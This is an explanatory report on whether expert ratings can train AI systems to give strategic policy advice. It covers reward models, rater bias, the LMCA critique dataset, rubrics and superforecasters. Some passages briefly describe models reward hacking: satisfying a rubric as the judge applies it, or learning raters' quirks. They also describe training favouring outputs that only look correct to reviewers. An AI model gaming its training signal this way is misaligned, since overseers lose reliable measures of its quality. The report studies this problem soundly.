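# Reliability of expert human ratings as a training signal for strategic advice

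## Why expert ratings are used to train AI advice

Developers can train AI systems to give strategic and policy advice by having qualified people rate what a model writes, then training the model to produce more answers like those rated highest. Ratings used this way are called a training signal. An expert rating can be a score, a ranking, or a verdict on each of several criteria, and it can apply to a piece of advice or to an argument. Strategic advice here means a recommendation for action under uncertainty where nobody can try the alternatives and compare them, for example on whether a state should join a treaty or whether a regulator should license a new technology. Developers rely on expert ratings because they usually cannot wait to see which advice worked.

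### A memo that events cannot grade

A ministry deciding whether to require testing of advanced AI models before release might ask an AI system for a memo. The memo might recommend that a government institute be required to test each model and be able to delay a release if it finds something dangerous. Governments face versions of this choice now. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026), the UK minister for AI, told Parliament that the country "cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess the risks of their own models. Narayan said the government had been working with developers and the United States to keep its AI Security Institute's access to the most powerful models before release. The memo goes further than this cooperation by proposing a legal duty.

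Suppose the ministry follows the advice and five years pass without a serious incident. The institute may have caught a dangerous model, but it may also be that no dangerous model was coming, or that developers launched their riskiest products elsewhere. To know which explanation is right, someone would have to see how the same five years would have gone in the same country without the requirement. Comparing countries is of limited help because few will adopt such a rule, they differ in many other ways, and a model fixed after testing in one country is also safer in the others.

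Luck also makes the record harder to interpret. Suppose the country faces a 10% chance of a serious incident over the five years, and that testing, if it works, halves this to 5%. An official starts out thinking it equally likely that testing works and that it does nothing. Five years without an incident under the requirement should raise the official's confidence that testing works from 50% to only about 51%, because that outcome was likely either way (95% if testing works, 90% if it doesn't). An incident would be more informative, lowering that confidence to 33%, but it still wouldn't settle whether testing works.

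The outcomes of strategic advice can also take years to arrive. Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the transition to advanced AI, proposes AI tools for forecasting and scenario planning in *Design sketches* (2026). The paper acknowledges that nobody can check until 2030 whether a system's description of 2030 was informative. A developer who needs to train a model this month cannot use that answer.

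### How ratings train a model

Developers can collect expert ratings within a month. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method, describes how the ratings are used in training. The developer first trains a language model on example questions with good answers, so that it follows instructions and writes a memo when asked for one. The model then writes several memos on the same question, and people compare them. The developer uses their choices to train a second model, called a reward model, which takes in any text and returns a single number predicting how raters would score it.

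In the common version, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, the scores r of two memos A and B give the probability that a rater prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred by a rater. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the raters' choices.

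Reinforcement learning is the last step. The language model writes new memos, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the language model's parameters so that whatever led to high scores becomes more likely. A few thousand earlier expert judgments may guide training on a far larger number of memos that no expert reads, which is why developers value the method and why errors in the judgments matter so much. Lambert calls the reward "at best a proxy objective" and describes the restraints that developers put on the training for that reason. He also points out that the preferred answer in such data is often not correct. It was better than the alternatives shown, but every memo in the comparison may have been bad.

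Developers can avoid most of this in mathematics and computer code, where a program can check the answers. In Lambert's example, a model is asked for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. A program extracts the final answer, compares it with 77 and gives a reward of 1 if they match. For a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, the program runs the model's code on inputs with known outputs. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of such training runs, Verma (2026) says that preference tuning uses a learned judge to teach taste, while training on checkable answers uses a program to teach judgment.

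Even code is harder to verify than it looks. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) observes that a program that fails its tests is wrong, but one that passes may still have faults the tests don't look for. Such a one-sided check is still very useful, but for most of what people ask of AI systems, no program could supply even that. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, training on program-checked answers fails for the vast majority of real-world tasks. Developers have responded with rubrics, written lists of criteria that a person or another model applies to each answer, and they use the resulting scores as rewards. Rubrics make the scoring more orderly, but it still depends on judgment, and *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that training pushes the model to pass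 the rubric as the judge applies it, regardless of what the rubric's author intended.

### Who wants AI strategic advisers

Several groups argue that developers should train AI to help with strategy, not just with tasks that programs can check. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) holds that good AI assistants could prevent catastrophic decisions by helping people make sense of fast-changing situations. It adds that better data and better ways to grade the work would bring such assistants sooner, and that even a few months could matter while AI is advancing quickly. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours makes a similar case in *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, which focuses on familiar human failures such as believing false information and mispredicting events. In business school research, *Can AI Do Strategy?* suggests that teaching machines to do strategy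 would also teach scholars what strategy consists of.

AI safety researchers make a more urgent argument. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* predicts that, as AI systems grow more capable, people who refuse to defer to them on more and more decisions will fall behind those who do. If so, AI systems will end up making strategic choices in areas with little or no feedback, and they should be trained to make them well beforehand. Ordinary development may not achieve this. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, a joint project of Redwood Research and the AI company Anthropic, point out that current training depends on abundant data and reliable feedback, so models are typically worse at tasks that nobody can verify by experiment or proof. Much of the work of reducing risks from AI involves such tasks. Without intervention,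 models' ability to build things could increasingly exceed their ability to advise on whether to build them. Expert ratings are an attempt to supply the missing feedback.

Officials are already using AI while the argument continues. Thomas (2026), in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, used a freedom-of-information request to report that the UK Ministry of Defence keeps no central record of AI use in its policy documents and leaves individual staff to verify AI output.

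### Agreement and correctness

One objection to using expert ratings is that an expert may approve of the testing memo even if its advice is wrong. A model trained on such ratings learns to give advice that experts approve of, whether or not it is right.

Reliability is how closely repeated ratings of the same item agree, whether they come from the same rater or different ones. Validity is how well ratings track the quality they are meant to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too heavy is reliable but is not a valid measure of weight.

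Two sorts of error affect these two properties. Random error differs between raters, and averaging their ratings reduces it. Shared bias is error that the raters have in common, so averaging does not remove it. Suppose five experts score the ministry's memo 7, 7, 8, 6 and 7 out of ten, but it deserves a 4 because it overlooks that the testing institute could not hire enough specialists for years. None of the five has ever run a testing body, and they all miss the omission. Their scores are within a point of their average of 7, but that average is three points too high. A more mixed panel gives the same memo 1, 7, 4, 2 and 6, which average to the correct score of 4 despite the wide disagreement.

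If n independent raters share a bias b and each has a typical random error of σ, the typical error of their average rating is √(b² + σ²/n). The table shows this error for raters like those on the two panels, on the same ten-point scale.

| Number of raters averaged | Typical error with shared bias of 3 and random error of 1 | Typical error with no shared bias and random error of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
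| 1 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 0.25 |

Adding ninety-five more experts like the ones who agree would barely improve the accuracy of the ratings. But an analyst who looked only at agreement, however it was measured, would keep those experts' ratings and discard those of the panel that disagreed. In real work, the analyst cannot check either panel's ratings against the true score, which is 4 in this example.

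Some shared bias is harmless in training. If experts gave every memo three points too many, the ranking of memos would not change, so the bias would not affect a reward model that learns from pairwise comparisons (judgments of which of two items is better). Shared bias does harm when it depends on a feature of the text. For example, experts who regard staffing plans as padding might give three extra points only to memos without one. They would then prefer a memo worth 4 that has no staffing plan to a memo worth 6 that includes one. With enough comparisons like this, the reward model learns to give staffing plans lower scores, and the language model learns to leave them out.

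### Hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, builds a general argument on this difficulty. It places tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, but many of them cause no problems. For example, people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus without being able to write down how, and human feedback has made models good at prose. The problems arise with "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria and whose results people also misjudge in systematic ways.

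Bowkis and colleagues argue that direct training on human feedback is not sufficient for tasks of this kind. Such training favours outputs that look correct to reviewers. If reviewers share a blind spot, training does not discourage the errors they miss, so the errors that survive are the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. Science has a way of correcting shared mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted a light-carrying aether, for example, until experiments and a better theory led physicists to abandon it. But that correction relied on repeated tests, and it works less well in fields where hypotheses are hard to verify. Bowkis and colleagues think that selecting and training better judges, or having them deliberate in a structured way, would help but probably not enough. They are more hopeful about training on easier tasks whose lessons carry over to harder ones, and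 about breaking hard judgments into easier ones, though they report unsolved problems with both.

The paper is about making advanced AI systems safe, and it offers an argument with examples, not an experiment on policy advice. Its argument applies to the ministry's memo in that the memo has no agreed marking scheme. It applies less in that policy advice leaves more room for trial and error, since a government can amend a testing rule after a year, whereas the paper is concerned with mistakes that nobody gets to correct. There is less room than it seems, though, because a ministry that cannot see what a different rule would have done may not know it has made a mistake. Whether experts' errors in judging such memos are mostly random or mostly shared is an open empirical question. More raters will fix the problem if the errors are mostly random, but more raters of the same sort will hide it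 if they are mostly shared. The answer may well differ between parts of the same memo.

Even if expert ratings are not sufficient, much of the case for using them remains. Ratings with modest validity could still train a weak model to stop writing memos that misstate the law or ignore the consequences of delay. Ministries already act on advice from human advisers whose past recommendations nobody has verified either.

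### What can be checked in part

The best reply to Bowkis and colleagues is that strategic advice can usually be checked at least in part. The memo will contain forecasts, such as that two large developers will publicly oppose the requirement within six months. Forethought points out that forecasting has clear feedback, since the outcomes become known and anyone can score the predictions. The memo will also cite statutes and budgets that a clerk can look up.

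The reasoning must also be consistent. Yamin, Fernandes and Koch (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, asked models for the probabilities of various outcomes, then held the evidence fixed while changing the stated values and the framing of the decision. Using 20 datasets, they trained models to keep their probabilities steady and to choose the action with the highest expected value. Coherence improved substantially, and the improvement often carried over to subjects and framings not used in training. The models also learned to recognise when missing information left no action justified. The same test could be applied to the memo. If an incident would cause a loss of 100 units and testing cuts its probability from 10% to 5%, testing is worth 5 units. A memo based on those figures should recommend the requirement if delay causes a loss of 3 units and oppose it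 if the loss is 8. If it recommends the requirement in both cases, a reviewer can identify the error without knowing whether an incident will occur.

Cooper and colleagues test models for a more basic kind of consistency, such as whether they ever rate two events together as more probable than one of them alone. The researchers also have experts rate arguments, which avoids some of the difficulty of verifying conclusions.

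These checks on reasoning resemble the software tests that *Negative-Only Policy Optimization* describes. Failing them counts against the memo, but passing proves little, because a model can reason coherently about probabilities that are badly wrong. Developers can combine checks with ratings. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes work in which a mixture of program-checked rewards for closed problems and rubric scores for open questions did better than either alone. For the ministry's memo, developers would use programs, clerks and the calendar wherever these can check it, and leave the rest to the experts: whether 5% was a sensible figure, how much delay the country should accept for a given cut in risk, and whether the memo has missed the consideration that should have decided the matter.

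## Choosing what experts should rate

After checking what it can of the testing memo with programs, with clerks and by waiting for results, the developer must decide what to ask the experts. An expert could say whether the ministry should follow the recommendation, score the memo out of ten, pick the better of two memos, mark the memo against a list of criteria, or judge how much one objection weakens it. The choice matters because a model can learn only what the answers record.

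### The parts of a memo

A recommendation rests on several kinds of statement, and experts can help with some more than others. The testing memo contains:

- Factual claims, such as that current law lets the institute request access to a model but not compel it.
- Forecasts. Time will settle some of these, such as whether large developers will oppose the requirement, but not others, such as that testing will cut the risk of a serious incident from 10% to 5%.
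- Value weights, such as counting an incident as a loss of 100 units and the delay to new products as a loss of 3. These are choices about what matters, and ministers have a better claim to make them than experts do.
- Inferences, such as that testing is therefore worth 5 units and the ministry should accept the delay.

Experts who disagree about any of these can also end up disagreeing about the recommendation. Suppose three experts all count an incident as a loss of 100 units. Expert A accepts the memo's other figures, so the requirement gains 2 units overall. Expert B accepts the same cut in risk but puts the loss from delay at 8, so the requirement loses 3. Expert C agrees with A about delay but thinks testing would cut the risk only to 8%, which is worth 2 units, so the requirement loses 1. B and C both reject the memo's recommendation. B disagrees with the memo about values and C disagrees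 about what testing can do, but a developer who recorded only their verdicts would give the model the same training signal from both.

### Five kinds of rating

Experts can give a verdict on the recommendation quickly, and of the five options it is the closest to what a minister wants to know. It is also the most prone to conclusion bias, which researchers can measure by experiment. If the memo recommends testing because its author misread a statute, an expert who already favours testing may still approve it.

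An overall score at least allows for degrees. An expert can give a 6 to a careful memo with a doubtful conclusion and a 3 to a careless one with a sound conclusion. But nobody can tell from a 6 which part of the memo lost marks, and one expert's 6 may reflect the same opinion as another's 8. Differences in how people and models use a scale can outweigh differences in judgment. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a simple case. Suppose experts mark every item either 0 or 1, and a model judges 80% of the items correctly. If the model answers in 0s and 1s, its mean squared error is 0.20. If it hedges by answering 0.17 and 0.83, the error falls to 0.16, although its judgment is no better. In the paper's own data, only a few leading models of 2025 had a lower error than they would have had by giving every item the average score.

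Pairwise comparison avoids this problem because even an expert who marks harshly has to rank one memo above the other. But it doesn't show how much better that memo is, or whether either is good enough to send to a minister. A developer who also has scores can recover the size of the difference. Cooper and colleagues weight each of a model's ranking errors by the gap between the expert's scores, so reversing two items scored 0.45 and 0.43 adds only 0.02 to the penalty. They reason that such a small preference may be noise.

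There is a trap in choosing the pairs. If one memo recommends testing and the other opposes it, an expert may simply pick a side, and the comparison becomes a verdict on the recommendation. Two memos that recommend the same thing for different reasons make a better pair. (TASTE, a test of models' judgment about AI safety research, also uses pairs, in its case of research proposals.)

Scoring a memo against a rubric shows where the memo fails and lets the developer send the legal criteria to a lawyer and the technical ones to an engineer. However, the scores leave out whatever the rubric's author forgot, which makes them more reliable but less valid. If the five experts who overlooked the institute's staffing problem had written the rubric, it would have had no line on staffing, and a sixth rater who knew about the problem would have had nowhere to record it.

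The narrowest request is to rate a single argument or a single critique, meaning a text that argues against a position. An expert shown the objection that the institute could not staff itself for years would judge how much of the memo's case depends on staffing and how far the objection undermines it. A supporter and an opponent of the requirement could give the same answers. This format does not assess the memo as a whole. If three independent critiques each reduce a reader's confidence in the memo by 30%, then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, of the original confidence remains. If all three make the same point, 70% remains. Someone still has to judge how much the critiques overlap and whether the decisive objection is one that nobody has written down.

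### The LMCA dataset

Cooper and colleagues chose the narrowest format for Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), a collection of positions, critiques of them and expert ratings of the critiques. They built it for what they call conceptual questions, which have no accessible true answer and no accepted method of settling them, but on which people can still make progress by arguing. For example, whether humans have free will is a conceptual question, but whether a chemical causes cancer isn't, because experiments can answer it. Many questions, including the ministry's, mix the two kinds.

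The project's thesis is that people can judge arguments about such questions more easily, and with less dispute, than they can judge the conclusions. Cooper and colleagues add that judging is easier when the rater sees an argument alongside the claims and objections it responds to, and sometimes when the rater judges one dimension at a time. Their example is utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that does the most good overall. One objection is that the theory gives answers most people find wrong in cases such as the trolley problem, in which one person must die to save several. Another is that it breaks down when the amounts of good are infinite. Philosophers who disagree about utilitarianism can agree that the objection about infinity is less central, and that it becomes nearly irrelevant if the theory's defender was only discussing finite cases. As evidence for the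 thesis, Cooper and colleagues point out that philosophers have settled few of their large debates, yet both sides often accept the same arguments as important, and that textbooks mostly teach arguments.

The 2025 paper describes 951 critiques of 442 positions, on topics that include AI safety, decision theory, ethics and politics. The positions come from sources including books, blogs, magazines and student coursework. Language models wrote about half of the critiques. Raters did not see who or what had written a critique, though they could often guess when a model had written it. A short position and critique took them 5 to 15 minutes.

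They scored each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions:

- Centrality is how badly the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false.
- Strength is how far the critique refutes those claims.
- Correctness is the share of the critique that is true.
- Clarity is how well a careful reader can pin down what the critique means.
- Dead weight is the share of the text that adds nothing to the argument.
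- Single issue is whether the critique keeps to one point.
- Overall is how good the critique is, all things considered.

Centrality and strength have numerical meanings. Suppose a position holds that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true and that either would establish Z, so Z has a 75% chance. Refuting X would lower that to 50%, a fall of one third, so a critique of X has a centrality of about 0.33. If the critique only half succeeds against X, its strength is 0.5. Their product, about 0.17, is the share of the position that the critique refutes. Raters start with this product and adjust it for insight, clarity and errors to get the overall score. A complete refutation that is badly written and full of mistakes might get only 0.5.

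Several rules in the rubric keep raters from rewarding a critique for its conclusion. Appeals to authority and complaints that would fit any text add nothing to a critique's strength score, and bare disagreement scores low. Raters must also imagine they are reading each critique for the first time, so that a good objection doesn't lose marks for being familiar. Under these rules, the objection that most technology companies oppose the testing requirement would score zero for strength, and the objection that the requirement could have unintended consequences would also score zero unless it named one.

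One of the paper's examples concerns a choice of public rules. The position favours approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, and claims among other things that it lets them express their preferences honestly without voting strategically. The critique describes a voter, Alice, who likes candidates A and B almost equally and hates C. If Alice is sure that C will lose but fears that B might beat A, she should vote for A alone. She therefore has to think strategically after all. Four raters gave it these scores (the products are worked out from them):

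| Rater | Centrality | Strength | Centrality × strength | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Finnveden | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Nguyen | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Oesterheld | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

Cooper and Finnveden seem to disagree widely about strength, but the products of their ratings almost match. A rater can treat the critique as a partly successful attack on the case for approval voting, or as a very successful attack on one of its lesser advantages. This ambiguity is so common that raters are compared only on the product.

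### The validation test

Cooper and colleagues randomly selected 52 critiques of 19 positions to measure how closely different people's ratings agree. Four people rated all of them, a fifth rated 43 and a sixth 23, each without seeing the others' scores. They then discussed the results and revised their ratings, spending seven to eight hours in two meetings and more time in writing. They were instructed to change a score only for a reason, not merely because others disagreed.

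The authors measured the distance between two sets of ratings with a weighted sum of the gaps (Δ) between them:

distance = 0.5 |Δ overall| + 0.2 |Δ (centrality × strength)| + 0.1 |Δ clarity| + 0.1 |Δ correctness| + 0.05 |Δ dead weight| + 0.05 |Δ single issue|

If the reference rating for clarity is below 0.5, only clarity and the overall score count, with equal weight, because nobody can reliably score the strength of a critique they can't understand. The table lists each group's average distance from the final average rating, from closest to furthest.

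| Ratings | All 52 critiques | Critiques that all six people rated |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 0.081 to 0.127 | 0.064 to 0.149 |
| Final | 0.058 to 0.069 | 0.044 to 0.065 |

GPT-5, the best model at the time, scored 0.169 on the full set. The comparison makes the people look slightly better than they should, because each person's own final score is included in the average. When four people rate an item, each person's distance from the group average is a quarter smaller than their distance from the average of the other three.

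Reviewing ratings before the meetings also helped. Cooper went back over most of hers with the best models' judgments to hand, which reduced her distance from the final average from 0.123 to 0.077. She thought the second look helped much more than the models did. A developer who cannot bring several experts together for a day may get a good part of the benefit by asking one expert to rate the same items twice.

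The raters narrowed most of their large disagreements to gaps of 0.3 or less. In one case, they largely agreed on a critique's strength while holding opposite views on whether its conclusion was right. Three disagreements stayed large:

- Raters read one text in different ways, and each found the other's reading implausible.
- Raters differed over a thought experiment about freedom. It compares someone born without legs to someone whose government removed their legs at birth, and asks whether only the second is unfree to walk. Overall scores for the critique that used it ran from 0.35 to 0.78.
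- The last was about policy. The position proposes that the state make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, relocating households if necessary. The critique replies that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. All four raters gave it full marks for centrality, but their overall scores ran from 0.13 to 0.70. They could not agree on how far the position's author had already taken the point into account, or "priced it in".

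The housing dispute is the one most like the ministry's problem. A critic of the testing memo might write that testing will delay useful products. The memo's author surely knew that and recommended testing anyway, so one expert may give the critique a very low rating while another thinks the memo gave delay far too little weight. The experts may disagree about how much weight each value deserves, and rating arguments more carefully would not resolve that disagreement.

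### How far the test supports the thesis

Cooper and colleagues conclude that rating arguments can substantially reduce subjectivity but cannot eliminate it. Their thesis compares how closely raters agree about critiques with how closely they agree about the positions' conclusions, but they report a figure only for critiques. The agreement between raters with opposite views is encouraging, but it concerns only one critique.

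The raters were also close colleagues who think about similar questions in similar ways, and the authors acknowledge that other raters might have produced different results. People with the same training are likely to share blind spots, and seven hours of discussion among them can correct misreadings without removing those blind spots. Outside the validation set, the dataset depends heavily on Cooper, who rated 946 of the 951 critiques, while the next most active rater scored 211. Other researchers who use the data inherit this dependence. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), for example, scores models on 747 LMCA critiques by their distance from a single reference rater.

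The mix of items probably also raises agreement between raters. The average overall score is just above 0.3, the critiques written by models are disproportionately weak, and the long ones written by the team are almost always strong. Hopeless critiques are easy to tell from excellent ones. The raters found it much harder to justify exact strength scores between about 0.2 and 0.8, and sometimes found no concrete reason for scoring two critiques in that range differently. Serious objections to a competent policy memo would mostly score in that range.

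Most of the hard disputes came from differences of interpretation rather than differences over conclusions. This supports the thesis, and developers can reduce such disputes. They can attach a note to the memo stating its exact conclusion and the considerations its author had already weighed. They can also ask for fully spelled-out critiques, since raters tend to read good points into vague ones. But raters' views about the conclusion can still affect their ratings. If a critique denies a premise on which the whole position depends, the rater has to decide who is right about the premise.

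### The 2026 release and current scores

In August 2026 Cooper and colleagues released a larger version of LMCA, with 2,140 ratings of 1,461 arguments against 560 positions. The 2025 paper had 1,458 ratings of 951 critiques. Cooper is still the main rater and scored all but 16 of the arguments in the larger version.

The headline measure has also changed. According to Epoch AI, a research group that publishes the results, a model's LMCA score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the average of the experts' overall ratings, multiplied by 100. A constant difference in severity does not affect correlation, so marking every argument 0.1 too low does not reduce a model's score. The estimated ceiling is about 85, because the experts' ratings are noisy and even an ideal judge would not reproduce them exactly. A score well above that would suggest that a model had learned the raters'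 quirks.

LMCA makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, while a test of logical consistency and a set of questions on decision theory make up 20% each. Cooper and colleagues estimate the index's ceiling at 91, which a model would reach by scoring 85 on LMCA and 100 on the other two. The leader in August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 on the index. Since the other tests can contribute at most 40 points, its LMCA score must have been at least 56. Cooper and colleagues report that even the best LMCA scores were well below the ceiling, and they loosely expect models to start reaching it around the middle of 2027.

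Later evidence also supports this. In September 2026, Anthropic published findings from the AI evaluation organisation METR on the then-new Claude Mythos 5.1. The model generally did better than public models on METR's tests but remained below expert level on LMCA. METR found it especially strong at tasks with clear measures of success and plenty of feedback.

These scores measure agreement with a small group of like-minded raters. As models approach the ceiling, the dataset will stop showing whether they are improving unless more people rate each argument. The 2025 paper proposed this, along with adding harder arguments.

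### Rubrics that professionals write

LMCA applies the same seven dimensions to every critique. For *HealthBench*, Arora and colleagues (2025) instead had 262 physicians write separate criteria for each of 5,000 conversations about health. Each criterion carries points, which are negative if it describes a fault. A language model decides which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible.

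For the testing memo, officials and engineers might give 8 points for explaining what happens to models already on sale, 5 for a staffing plan and 3 for naming who hears appeals. They might subtract 6 for relying on a legal power that the institute does not have. A memo that covers existing models and appeals but relies on a power the institute lacks would score (8 + 3 − 6) / 16, or about 0.31. The developer can see at once what to fix, but the points themselves contain value judgments, such as the decision that existing models matter more than staffing.

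*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal et al., 2025) used such checklists for training. Language models drafted the criteria, using reference answers in place of direct guidance from experts. Training on the resulting checklist scores improved a model's HealthBench results more than training on a single overall score from a judge. HealthBench also uses checklists, so some of the gain may come from learning to satisfy checklists in general. Policy is a harder case than medicine because physicians can draw on clinical guidelines that most of their colleagues accept, while there is no comparable standard for what advice on AI testing must contain.

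### When stated criteria do not match the scores

A rubric also assumes that experts can put into words what they look for. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) found reasons to doubt this in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*. Nine experts, three from language-technology research and six from the IT industry, scored business proposals generated from patents, then completed a questionnaire about their background, their criteria for each of six dimensions and their reasoning on some examples.

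The researchers tried to make a language model reproduce each expert's scores. One method they used was model editing, which changes a small part of a model's parameters to insert new information. They compared edits that used only the expert's background with edits that also used the stated criteria. Adding the criteria made the model's scores match the expert's less often for seven of the nine experts, made no difference for one and helped one. In the worst case, the share of exact matches fell from 32% to 18%. When the edits also included the experts' reasoning, the scores still matched less often than with background alone for seven of the nine.

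Lin and colleagues suggest that much expert judgment is tacit, meaning that people use it without being able to state it, but their study leaves room for other explanations. The base model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, is small by current standards and may have handled long descriptions badly. The experts also wrote their criteria after scoring, so they may have been rationalising judgments they had already made. In LMCA, the raters had the rubric in front of them while scoring and could revise it when it failed. The business study is therefore evidence against asking experts afterwards how they decided, but it is much weaker evidence about rubrics they agree on beforehand.

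The experts' scores were also unstable. When they scored some proposals again about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point. The paper gives no count of these repeated scores, and the percentages would fit a sample as small as eight. Even so, no written criteria could predict both sets of scores perfectly.

Experts' ratings were much easier to imitate on some dimensions than on others. The edited models matched the experts exactly about 36% of the time on technical validity, 34% on market size and 33% on specificity, but less than 10% of the time on competitive advantage, customer need and innovativeness. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to how much a rater can judge from the text alone. Market size doesn't fit that explanation well, because they elsewhere list it among the dimensions that require outside knowledge. If the pattern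 holds for policy advice, a model would learn to imitate experts' ratings of legal accuracy sooner than their ratings of whether a memo identifies the most important consideration.

### A rating plan for the memo

The developer of the testing memo can use more than one rating format. A short rubric suits what professionals agree a memo must contain, if they write it before scoring, try it on a few memos and leave space for faults it doesn't cover. Rating individual critiques suits the disputed inferences, such as whether the staffing problem defeats the recommendation. Comparing memos that reach the same recommendation can reveal qualities that experts recognise but can't list.

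Value weights need separate treatment. The ministry can fix them in the question, for example by telling every expert to count an incident as a loss of 100 units and the delay as a loss of 3. Expert B, who would have put the delay at 8, can then judge whether the memo's reasoning is sound given the ministry's priorities, and record the objection to those priorities in a separate field. The developer should exclude that field from the score. The developer should also keep every expert's first rating even after discussion changes it, as the LMCA team did, because only the first ratings show how much the experts agreed before they talked.

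## Choosing between superforecasters and subject experts

After planning the ratings, the developer needs to choose raters. Subject experts know the field that the testing memo covers, such as machine learning, administrative law or running an inspectorate. Superforecasters have a record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on other subjects. Nobody selected either group for skill at grading advice, so the developer has to work out how well their other skills carry over.

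### How people earn each label

People qualify as subject experts through their degrees, publications, jobs and reputation among colleagues. These credentials are evidence of knowledge. For example, an engineer who has tested AI models can probably say whether the memo's proposed tests are feasible. But the credentials are much weaker evidence of how accurately the engineer predicts events, because most experts never make forecasts that anyone scores.

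Superforecasters earn the label through their forecasting scores, usually Brier scores. A Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while someone who answers 50% every time averages 0.25. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a report on a recurring survey about AI, most superforecasters qualified through a US government tournament in the early 2010s. Others did very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting website, and the company that runs it added them to its pool.

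A forecast can't be scored until the outcome is known, so tournaments favour questions that resolve within months. The label "superforecaster" therefore indicates accuracy on short-term questions with clear answers. *Asking Better Questions* (Dardaman and Gupta, 2023), a paper on forecasting for business and policy leaders, goes further and describes superforecasters as people "whose insights will be most reliable". A ranking of forecasts doesn't support that claim about insights in general, and much of what a grader must judge in the testing memo is not a forecast.

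### Tetlock's studies of expert judgment

The preference for superforecasters goes back to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. In the 1980s, Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). Over the next two decades, he collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Many questions offered three outcomes, such as a quantity rising, falling or staying about the same.

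In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock reported that the experts did little better on average than if they had given every outcome the same chance, and worse than simple rules that extended recent trends. Specialists were no more accurate in their own field than experts from other fields.

The experts in Tetlock's study clearly beat undergraduates who had read short briefings on the same questions, so knowledge helped up to a point, and the study doesn't support the common reading that experts are useless. The experts also differed widely in how they thought. Those who drew on many ideas and doubted their own conclusions were more accurate than those who applied one big theory to everything. Tetlock tested only forecasts, and a specialist who could not say when the Soviet Union would collapse might still have noticed at once that a memo misdescribed how its government worked.

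From 2011 to 2015, Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and their colleagues ran the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers for a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. Each year they named the top 2% superforecasters and put them in teams together. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that superforecasters typically stayed in the top 2% the following year. Only about one in fifty would have done so if luck had decided the rankings. The best forecasters were more intelligent and knew more about politics than the other volunteers, who were already well above average. They were also more open-minded and spent longer thinking about their forecasts and updating them. Training in probability and working in teams also improved accuracy.

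The project's most famous result is that its forecasters beat intelligence analysts with access to classified information by about 30%. That figure compares a pooled forecast from thousands of ordinary volunteers and several dozen superforecasters with the prices on an internal prediction market, where analysts traded on the same questions. A prediction market among the volunteers did only slightly better than the analysts' market, so much of the 30% may come from a better way of combining forecasts. The questions also ranged widely and analysts tend to specialise, so many analysts were probably forecasting outside their own field. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, has since said it has no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst in that study.

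In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), the consultancy Arb separates several claims that people conflate: that top forecasters beat the public, that they beat simple models, and that they beat experts. Evidence for the first two does not help a developer choose between forecasters and experts.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) compared superforecasters and experts more directly. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which Tetlock helped to found, ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, about half from each group. Participants made and explained forecasts about threats to humanity from AI, nuclear war, pathogens and other causes. FRI rewarded both accuracy and explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

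The two groups disagreed widely about the risk of human extinction. The median expert put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports minimal convergence over the tournament. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg et al., 2025) reports that after four months of discussion, with incentives to share their best arguments, neither group had materially changed the other's views.

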